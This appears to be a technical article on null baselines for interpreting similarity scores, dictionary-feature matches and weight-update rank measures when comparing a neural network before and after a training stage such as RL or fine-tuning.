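# Null baselines for judging how much a neural network's internals change between training stages

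## What is measured between training stages, and why a score needs a comparison

Large neural networks are trained in stages, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Test results show how a stage changed a model's behaviour. To measure how it changed the network's internals, researchers compare them before and after the stage and report a number, such as a similarity between 0 and 1 or the share of features in common. That number can be judged against a null baseline, which is the value, or the spread of values, that the same measurement takes when the change under study is absent. Methods for obtaining a baseline include shuffling inputs, repeating the training with another random seed and training on meaningless labels, and different baselines support different claims.

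*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a similarity of 0.94 between a language model and its reinforcement-learned version, and 0.56 for versions that learned the same task from fixed example answers. A score of 1 means identical, but whether 0.94 counts as a small change depends on what other training would have scored. If the same amount of ordinary pretraining had lowered the similarity to, say, 0.70, then reinforcement learning changed the model comparatively little. If pretraining had left it at 0.97, then reinforcement learning changed the model more than pretraining did. The 0.56 allows a comparison between the two ways of learning the task, but doesn't show how either compares with training in which nothing of interest happened.

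### Training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The later stages that shape its behaviour are together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones. Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights, from the end of every stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six: pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, SFT, DPO and RL.

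The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. One of the six, Apertus 1.5 8B, went through RL before DPO. Another, OLMo 3 7B, was post-trained in three separate ways from the same base model: for explicit reasoning, for conversation, and with RL but no SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes RL as the third stage of post-training, using roughly 100,000 prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Neighbouring stages thus differ in data, objective and length, and a before-and-after score doesn't separate these differences.

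### Representations and similarity scores

Researchers compare representations, dictionary features and weights before and after a training stage. A representation is the set of activation vectors that one layer produces on a fixed set of inputs. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, describes a representation as a matrix with one row per input, and defines a similarity measure as any function that turns two such matrices into a single number. Both models must receive the same inputs so that the rows correspond, but the columns don't have to correspond, and the two layers can differ in width.

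Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed what has become one of the most common scores, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Their idea was to avoid matching the neurons of one network with the neurons of the other. One first measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, and then compares the two patterns. With inner products as the measure of similarity, and with every column shifted so that it averages zero, linear CKA is

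$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $X$ is the representation before the stage, $Y$ the one after it, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Suppose a layer of two neurons receives four inputs, and its activation vectors before the stage are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training doubles the first neuron's output and leaves the second unchanged, so the vectors become (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Let these vectors be the rows of $X$ before the stage and $Y$ after it. All columns already average zero, and the three matrix products needed for the score are diagonal. $X^\top X$ has diagonal entries 2 and 2, so its norm is $\sqrt{8}$. $Y^\top Y$ has 8 and 2, with norm $\sqrt{68}$, and $Y^\top X$ has 4 and 2, with squared norm 20. The score is $20/\sqrt{8\cdot 68}\approx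 0.86$.

Doubling both neurons would have given exactly 1, and so would any rotation of the four points. In general, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), linear CKA equals 1 exactly when the two centered tables of inner products are positive multiples of each other. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, since reordering a layer's neurons rotates or reflects its activation space without changing what the network can compute. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA geometrically as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, so a score of 0.86 corresponds to an angle of 31 degrees. The angle is more concrete than the score, but it is no easier to call large or small.

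To compute mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), one lists the k other inputs whose activation vectors are closest to each input's in each model, then takes the fraction that appears in both models' lists. The score is the average of these fractions over all inputs. If six of a text's ten nearest neighbours are still among its ten nearest after training, that text contributes 0.6. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out, mKNN compares which inputs are neighbours but not how far apart they are, so a high score does not imply similarity in every other respect.

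The 0.94 is a CKNNA score, which is CKA computed only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The formula for CKNNA differs between papers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, a pair that stops being neighbours drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) keeps each model's own neighbour pairs in the denominator, so a lost pair can lower the score. Two CKNNA values may therefore be on different scales, and a baseline is only useful if it is computed with the same code as the score.

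### Dictionary features

A similarity score summarizes a whole layer, so it doesn't show which concepts appeared or disappeared. To find out, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. It has an encoder vector, which determines when the latent switches on, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the sum. Researchers treat latents as candidate features of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) includes examples of latents for percent signs and for adverbs of frequency such as "often".

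Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose compute the cosine similarity between the latents of one dictionary and those of the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They do this once with encoder vectors and once with decoder vectors, and call a latent shared if both pairings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The match rate is the share of latents that pass this test. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a strict rate of this kind and a looser one, which requires only that a latent's decoder vector have a similarity above 0.7 with some decoder vector in the other dictionary. The looser rule always gives a rate at least as high as the strict one, so a match rate is hard to use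 unless its rule is stated.

A crosscoder does away with the pairing. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a sparse dictionary that learns from several layers or several models jointly. In the two-model case each latent $j$ has one strength $f_j$ per input, common to both models, and a separate direction for each model:

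$$h^{\text{before}}\approx b^{\text{before}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{before}},\qquad h^{\text{after}}\approx b^{\text{after}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{after}}$$

The measurement compares the lengths of the two directions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) divides the length of the "before" direction by the sum of both lengths. A value near 0.5 marks a shared latent, and a value near 1 marks one that belongs only to the earlier model. Lindsey and colleagues applied a crosscoder with a million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand latents specific to each, or about half a percent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual training loss can shrink a direction to zero in one model even though the concept is present in both, so the latents specific to the fine-tuned model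 may not all be concepts that fine-tuning added.

### Weights and inherited coordinates

The most direct comparison subtracts the weight matrix before the stage from the one after it. Researchers report the size of this weight update, the share of entries that changed, or the number of directions it uses. These measurements can mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues examined an earlier claim that RL changes only a sparse subset of the weights, and found that in their setting the sparsity came from bfloat16, a number format so coarse that small updates are lost to rounding. The same training in the finer float32 format produced models with identical performance and no sparsity.

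Subtraction makes sense here only because the later model was trained from the earlier one. The hidden units of a layer can be reordered, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function the network computes. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, therefore had to permute the units of one independently trained network to line them up with another before merging the two. Without that step, neuron 300 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 300 in the other. A model trained from an earlier one rarely has this problem, because training moves the weights in small steps from their earlier values. Neuron 300 normally keeps its place, and so do the directions that carry features.

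Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured how much this matters. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained it on chest X-rays, sometimes from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs and sometimes from random weights. Their CKA scores, rounded, were these:

| Pair of networks | First convolution | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
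|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network and its pretrained parent | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two networks fine-tuned from the same parent | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two networks trained from random weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The near-zero bottom row is lower than one would expect, since Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA does pick out corresponding layers in networks with different random starts. The ranking of the rows is therefore a safer guide than their levels, and it is clear enough. At every layer, the two fine-tuned networks resemble each other more than the fine-tuned network resembles its parent, which would not be visible from a parent-to-child score alone. Fine-tuning apparently made some of the same changes in both runs.

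Distances between weights follow a similar pattern. After training on clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart, while two networks trained from random weights were 822 units apart. Neyshabur and colleagues also blended the weights of pairs of networks in varying proportions. Blends of two fine-tuned networks kept their performance, but blends of two networks trained from random weights performed badly at intermediate proportions, even when both had started from the *same* random weights. A common starting point is therefore not enough. Pretraining must first bring the network to a region of good solutions that later training does not leave.

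In comparisons between training stages, the similarity score starts at 1 and training lowers it. A score of 0.94 between a checkpoint and its descendant may therefore be what any light training would produce, though the same score would be remarkable between two networks trained from scratch.

### The null hypothesis and four questions

Klabunde and colleagues observe that representational similarity has no general ground truth, because models differ in too many ways for one number to be the correct one. A score therefore has to be interpreted by comparison. The standard statistical method starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect under study is absent. The researcher works out what the measurement would give if that assumption held, usually by producing cases where it does, and checks how unusual the observed value is among them.

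Gröger and colleagues, who call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline", take as their null hypothesis that two representations have no relationship. They keep the rows of one matrix in place, shuffle the rows of the other so that the vector for one input is paired with the vector for another, and recompute the score many times. In the worked case above, there are 24 ways to pair the four inputs, and the average CKA over all of them is 0.57, which makes the 0.86 look less impressive. Gröger and colleagues measure how unusual a score is with the proportion $p=(1+m)/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of null scores and $m$ is the number of them at least as high as the observed score. At least 19 null scores are needed for $p$ to reach 0.05. Shuffling takes little compute, but 19 is a lot when each null score requires a training run, and researchers may have to settle for a rougher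 comparison with a handful of runs.

"The effect is absent" can mean quite different things when comparing two training stages, and using a baseline meant for a different question causes much confusion.

| Question | Case in which the effect is absent | What the observed similarity must do |
|---|---|---|
| Are the two models related at all? | The same two models, with inputs paired at random | Exceed the shuffled scores |
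| Is the change larger than rerun noise? | Repeat runs: same starting checkpoint, same recipe, another seed | Fall below the scores of repeat runs with each other |
| Is it larger than any equal amount of training causes? | The same checkpoint after as much training on something else | Fall below the scores of those runs with the starting checkpoint |
| Is it due to the content of the training? | The same recipe with the content taken out, for example with random labels | Differ from the score of the run without content |

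Relatedness is easy to show, because nearly any model trained from an earlier one scores far above the shuffled baseline. Such a score shows that something of the earlier model survived, but "preserved" is too strong a word because much may still have changed.

When the baseline is rerun noise, the null hypothesis predicts a high similarity score, and a low score is evidence against it. This noise can be considerable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small perturbations drive training runs apart, found that more pretraining does not necessarily make later fine-tuning more stable. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used such noise to set a threshold, counting a difference as detectable only if it exceeds the difference between networks with different random initializations. They then deleted directions from the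 last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the weakest. CKA showed no detectable change until 97% of the directions were gone, even though the accuracy of a simple classifier reading sentiment from the layer had by then fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. However, their threshold came from models pretrained separately from scratch, so it would be far too lenient for comparing a model with the checkpoint it was trained from. The proper reference there is a second run from the same checkpoint.

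A change can exceed the rerun threshold without being specific to RL. Suppose two repeats of an RL run have a similarity score of 0.99 with each other and 0.94 with their common starting point. The shift is reproducible, but the same amount of continued pretraining might have produced one just as large. That comparison depends on whether the amount is measured in tokens, optimizer steps or hours on the same hardware, since matching one may not match the others. Isolating the effect of the information in the rewards is even harder. If RL with random rewards also ended at 0.94, the score would reflect the training procedure, its learning rate and its length, and would not be evidence that information in the rewards had changed the model's internals.

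### When the measuring tool varies

CKA and mKNN always return the same number for the same activations, although the researcher still chooses the inputs, the layer and k. An SAE or a crosscoder is trained from a random seed, so two of them can differ even if the model under study has not changed. In one case, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same activations shared only 30% of their latents. If a researcher trained one SAE before a stage and another after it, and found that they shared 30% of their latents, that result would not be evidence that the stage changed anything.

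A latent without a partner isn't necessarily a mistake. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) argues that different seeds can divide the same small group of directions into different latents. Dictionary comparisons therefore need an additional null case that similarity scores don't, in which a dictionary is retrained on an unchanged model.

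## Chance level: similarity scores when inputs are paired at random

Random pairing takes the least compute of any baseline because it needs no further training and reuses activations the researcher already has. Gröger and colleagues turned random pairing into a procedure that works for any similarity measure and returns a threshold, a p-value and a corrected score.

### The shuffling procedure

To estimate the chance level of similarity between two representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same $n$ inputs, for example from one layer before and after a training stage, we randomly shuffle the rows of $Y$ against those of $X$ and recompute the score. Repeating this $K$ times gives $K$ null scores. Shuffling preserves each representation's width, spread and clusters, and removes only the correspondence between the two.

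Next, sort the null scores together with the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$. The threshold at significance level $\alpha$ is

$$\tau_\alpha = s_{(\lceil (1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil)}$$

where the subscript is a position in the sorted list, counted from the lowest score. With $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 191st of 201 scores. The p-value introduced earlier, $p=(1+m)/(K+1)$, can't fall below about 0.005 with 200 shuffles. If two representations are in fact unrelated, the observed score exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

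A p-value measures how unusual a score is, but not how far it lies above chance. For that, Gröger and colleagues rescale the score:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau_\alpha}{s_{\max}-\tau_\alpha},\,0\right)$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. Scores at or below the threshold become 0, and a perfect score remains 1. A score of 0.94 becomes 0.70 if the threshold is 0.80, but stays at 0.94 if the threshold is 0.04.

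In the earlier example with four inputs, where training doubled the output of one of two neurons, the CKA was 0.86. Of the 24 possible pairings, eight give this score and the other sixteen give 0.43. A third of the pairings score as high as the correct one, so $p$ is 1/3. Four inputs are too few to show that the two representations are related, even though one is a stretched copy of the other.

Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For CKA this takes about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old consumer graphics card, because a table is computed once and each shuffle only relabels its rows. The 5% guarantee assumes that the rows are interchangeable when there is no relationship, which fails when rows come in groups. For example, if each row is a token and one document supplies hundreds of them, shuffling freely can make a score look more unusual than it is. Shuffling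 within groups or moving whole groups avoids this problem.

### Why chance level is not zero

Unrelated representations can have a CKA well above zero. The numerator of CKA is a sum of squares, so accidental correlations between neurons add up instead of cancelling.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n\times d$ matrices of independent standard normal numbers, with $n$ large enough to ignore the centering. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is the inner product of two unrelated columns. It averages zero, but its square averages $n$, and there are $d^2$ such entries, so $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$ is about $nd^2$. The matrix $X^\top X$ has $d$ diagonal entries of about $n$, which contribute $n^2d$ to its squared norm. Its off-diagonal entries contribute about another $nd^2$. The squared norm is then $nd(n+d)$, and the same holds for $Y^\top Y$, which gives

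$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

For a layer of width 4,096 and 1,000 inputs, chance level is about 0.80. With 100,000 inputs it is about 0.04.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use a slightly more exact formula that also allows unequal widths $d_x$ and $d_y$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_x}{d_x+n+1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{d_y}{d_y+n+1}}$$

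A random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns was compared with other random matrices of between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula predicts that the similarity score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns increases over that range, even though the matrices are unrelated.

Real activations don't fill their layer evenly. A few directions usually carry much of the variation, so the effective dimension is smaller than the width and chance level is lower than $d/(n+d)$. Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all pairings, a classical result for the RV coefficient, which is an older name for linear CKA:

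$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of a representation, and PR is its participation ratio. PR is 1 if a single direction carries all the variation and $r$ if $r$ directions share it equally. In the example with four inputs, PR is 2 before training and 1.47 after, and the formula gives 0.57, the average over the 24 pairings. If a layer of width 4,096 had a participation ratio of only 50, chance level for 1,000 inputs would be 0.05 instead of 0.80. Width alone is a poor guide to chance level, and shuffling the actual activations or computing their participation ratios is better.

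Width also inflates CKA when two representations share part of their signal, as Gröger and colleagues prove for Gaussian data. With unlimited inputs, the score would settle at a value below 1, but with a fixed number of inputs it tends to 1 as the layers get wider. A study with few inputs and wide layers can therefore underestimate how much a training stage changed the representations.

### Neighbour overlap

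Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) has a much simpler chance level. After shuffling $n$ inputs, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has a $k/(n-1)$ probability of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, so this is also the expected overlap. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs it is 0.01, regardless of width or effective dimension.

The number of inputs still affects the score. Shi and colleagues measured mKNN with $k=10$ between vision and language models on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images. The median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. With more inputs, each input's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it, so the measure tests agreement at a finer scale. mKNN values measured with the same $k$ on different numbers of inputs are therefore not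 comparable, though scores were roughly comparable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

The 0.94 for the reinforcement-learned model is a CKNNA score, which is harder to compare with chance because the chance level depends on the version of CKNNA used. When inputs are paired at random, few neighbour pairs are shared. Gröger and colleagues' version still counts the unshared pairs in its denominator, which keeps the chance level low, but in Shenfeld and colleagues' version a random pairing could score well on the few shared pairs.

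### Debiased CKA

An alternative to correcting CKA by shuffling is to remove the source of the inflation from the formula. In each of CKA's two tables of inner products, the diagonal holds each input's product with itself, which is never negative. A shuffle moves diagonal entries only to other places on the diagonal, so every pairing multiplies large positive entries in one table by large positive entries in the other. In the Gaussian case, each of the $n$ diagonal entries is about $d$ in both tables, so their products add about $nd^2$ to the numerator, which accounts for all of the chance similarity derived above.

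Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centering to match. Each remaining entry $a_{ij}$ of a table becomes

$$\tilde a_{ij}=a_{ij}-\frac{\sum_{\ell}a_{i\ell}+\sum_{k}a_{kj}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{k,\ell}a_{k\ell}}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

The score is the inner product of the two adjusted tables divided by the product of their norms, and it ranges from −1 to 1. When inputs are paired at random, the score averages exactly zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs.

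For the four inputs, debiased CKA is 1 under eight pairings and −0.5 under the other sixteen, so its average over all pairings, the chance level, is zero, as it should be. A third of the pairings still score as high as the correct one, so $p$ remains 1/3, because debiasing doesn't make a small sample more informative.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than after shuffling. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and positive for the correct pairing in the early visual areas. Only debiased CKA reproduced the known correspondence between early visual areas and early network layers. In language models, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a representation raises its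 ordinary CKA but not its debiased CKA. Ordinary CKA could therefore show greater similarity when a training stage has only made activations noisier.

Debiased CKA can still have some bias when neurons are a random sample. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA is unbiased in all such cases. Their proof considers a population of neurons in which a proportion $p$ respond like those of another network and the rest respond in an unrelated way. The true CKA is then $p/\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}$, which is not a polynomial in $p$. The average of any estimator computed from finitely many sampled neurons is a polynomial in $p$, so it can't equal the true CKA across a range of $p$.

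Sampling neurons can reverse the direction of the error. Two independent Gaussian representations with $d$ neurons each, compared on $n$ inputs, score $d/(n+d)$. If those neurons are the whole layer, this score is too high, because the correct value is 0. If they are a small sample from two unlimited populations, the score is too low. Xiong and colleagues point out that the populations then have identical tables of inner products, so the correct value is 1. The usual debiased CKA corrects only for the sampling of inputs, which makes this second error worse. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that it can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations, and proposes an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. Brain recordings always have this problem, but researchers who compare checkpoints can avoid it by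 storing every neuron in a layer instead of a random subset.

### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all pairs and report the highest score. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average. Gröger and colleagues show that for $M$ pairs whose chance scores have mean $\mu$ and fluctuations of size $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most $\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $C$ is a constant. In their simulations with unrelated random layers, the maximum was higher for 128-layer networks than for two-layer ones.

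When a comparison reports the highest score across all layer pairs, that maximum needs its own null distribution. Correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum isn't enough, because the search still favors pairs that scored high by chance. To build the null distribution, one draws a single random order of the inputs, applies it to every layer of the second network, recomputes the scores for all pairs and records the highest. Repeating this $K$ times gives $K$ null maxima, which replace the null scores in the formulas for the threshold, the p-value and the calibrated score. Using one order for all layers preserves the relationships between layers of the same network. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses the same procedure.

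### The dispute over convergence

The corrections had a large effect on the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity between vision and language models rises with the capability of the language model. But more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and greater width and depth both raise the scores that unrelated models would get.

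Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 image–text pairs, using 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, and calibrated the maximum similarity over layers. The correlation between linear CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

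In their October 2026 reply, Shi and colleagues arrange measures of agreement in a lattice. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Exact agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which implies agreement on every neighbour list, but the reverse doesn't hold. If training stretched large distances more than small ones but kept their order, mKNN would remain 1 while CKA fell, so the same two models can have high neighbour overlap and low CKA.

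Their main objection is to the calibrated maximum. For mKNN, every layer pair has the same chance level. For CKA, chance level grows with effective dimension, and the threshold for the maximum lies near the highest chance level of any layer pair. That pair may not have the highest real score. Suppose a small model has a maximum of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.35 and 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.13, so the larger model ranks lower despite its higher raw score.

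Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
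| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. This makes the calibrated maximum weak evidence against global convergence, but it doesn't establish convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, so no trend within them can be statistically significant. Correcting each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. Simpler preprocessing of the activations turned the mid-depth BLOOMZ trends negative for both CKA and mKNN.

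The two papers also differ on how much calibration changes the trend in debiased CKA. The trend moved by 0.06 or less in the four families, but Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01 across all their models. This larger fall remains unexplained. A small change is expected because the chance level is zero for every layer pair, and a nearly constant threshold should hardly reorder the models.

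### A model and its descendant

A layer's width stays the same between training stages, and each layer can be compared with itself, so there is no need to search for the best pair. Chance level can still shift if training changes the effective dimension. With 1,000 inputs, two representations with participation ratios of 100 have a chance level of 0.10. If training reduces one of those ratios to 25, chance level drops to 0.05. Ordinary CKA scores from different layers or stages may therefore have different chance levels. Debiased CKA or calibration gives them a common baseline.

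Beating chance is very easy, though, and a model's descendant almost always does it. Even models that share no weights can. All 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model passed at the 5% level, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. A parent-to-child score as low as the 0.05 in the last layer of the chest X-ray classifier is still worth checking against chance.

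With enough inputs, similarities of 0.94 and 0.56 can both have the lowest possible p-value. Shuffling therefore gives the similarity expected by chance, but it can't show whether a drop from 1 to 0.94 is large, because none of the null scores measures the effect of training.

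## Random weight changes as a reference for weight updates

Shuffling inputs breaks the link between two sets of activations, whereas a random matrix of the same shape as a weight update can imitate a change to the network itself. Computing a statistic on the update and the random matrix shows how far the update differs from noise. Adding the random matrix to the model shows what an arbitrary change of that size would do. Neither comparison requires training. Researchers have mainly applied them to rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix uses.

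### Measures of rank

A singular value decomposition expresses an $m\times n$ matrix as a sum of at most $r=\min(m,n)$ parts. Each part, or direction, turns one pattern in the layer's input into one pattern in its output, scaled by its singular value $\sigma_i$. The squared singular values add up to the matrix's energy, which is the sum of its squared entries.

Rank in the strict sense is the number of singular values above zero. Real weight updates nearly always have full rank by this definition, because even a tiny singular value counts, so researchers use softer measures. The threshold count includes only singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy. The entropy effective rank (eRank) and the stable rank (sr) are

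$$\mathrm{eRank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big),\quad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad\quad \mathrm{sr}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. Both equal $r$ when all singular values are the same, and 1 when only one is above zero.

The measures can disagree badly between these extremes. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Its strongest direction holds 100 of the 199 units of energy.

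| Measure | One strong direction and 99 weak ones | Random 100 × 100 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | about 99 |
| Effective rank | 88 | about 80 |
| Energy rank | 81 | about 51 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | about 25 |

The first three measures make this matrix look more diffuse than noise, because they mostly reflect the 99 weak directions. Its stable rank is about 12 times lower than that of noise, because half the energy is in one direction. Both descriptions are correct. The right-hand column also shows that 100 is the wrong reference value for most of these measures, since a matrix with no structure doesn't reach it.

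The noise value of stable rank has a simple formula. If the entries of an $m\times n$ matrix are independent standard normal numbers, its energy is about $mn$ and its largest singular value is about $\sqrt m+\sqrt n$, so

$$\mathrm{sr}\approx\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}$$

For a square matrix this is $n/4$, a quarter of full rank. For a 4,864 by 896 matrix it is 49% of full rank, so the reference must have the same shape as the update. It doesn't need the same norm, because multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves all four measures unchanged.

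### Fine-tuning updates against noise

Published descriptions of weight updates as high-rank have often not compared them with random changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined four models after RL or preference training. The updates had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum rank, which they call "nearly full-rank", but a random matrix would have a rank just as high.

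Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B further on code and found that its updates had an energy rank 10 to 100 times higher than the ranks typical of LoRA, a method that restricts training to low-rank updates. They also found that adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix produced singular values much like those of the fine-tuned matrix, and concluded that the fine-tuned matrix's singular values were not extraordinary. However, this compares whole weight matrices, in which a small update is hard to detect.

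Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the updates themselves with noise, one measure at a time. Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on 10,000 instruction examples. Training made three passes through the data, each of slightly under two million tokens. Other runs used Wikipedia text, code, scrambled text or preference pairs. For the noise baseline, Altaf subtracted one random initialization of the same model from another. Averaged over the 168 matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results as fractions of full rank were these:

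| Measure | Instruction update | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.996 |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.928 |
| Energy rank | 0.541 | 0.590 | 0.716 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.436 |

The update's threshold count is only 2% below that of noise, but its stable rank is 78% below. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the update's energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, and a long tail of weaker directions holds most of the rest. One outlier doesn't explain the gap, because removing the strongest direction from both matrices still leaves stable ranks of 0.126 for the update and 0.440 for noise. The threshold count depends heavily on the 1% cutoff. With a 10% cutoff, the update's count would have been 18% below that of noise.

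Altaf also measured thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Seven paired a base model with its instruction-tuned version, three paired a base model with its specialist version for code or mathematics, and three were successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B. The reference was one Gaussian matrix per weight matrix. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gave a stable rank of 0.434, close to the 0.436 from the pair of random initializations. For every pair of models, the threshold count was 91% to 99% of full rank, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of the Gaussian reference.

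### Harder references than noise

A Gaussian matrix has no structure, so almost anything training produces will differ from it. The pretrained weights are a stricter reference. Their stable rank on Qwen2.5-0.5B is 0.178, far below that of a Gaussian matrix, and the instruction update's is about half that. On average, then, the update is more concentrated than the weights it modifies. But in the matrices that carry the MLP's output back to the rest of the network, the two are about equal, at 0.139 for the update and 0.135 for the weights.

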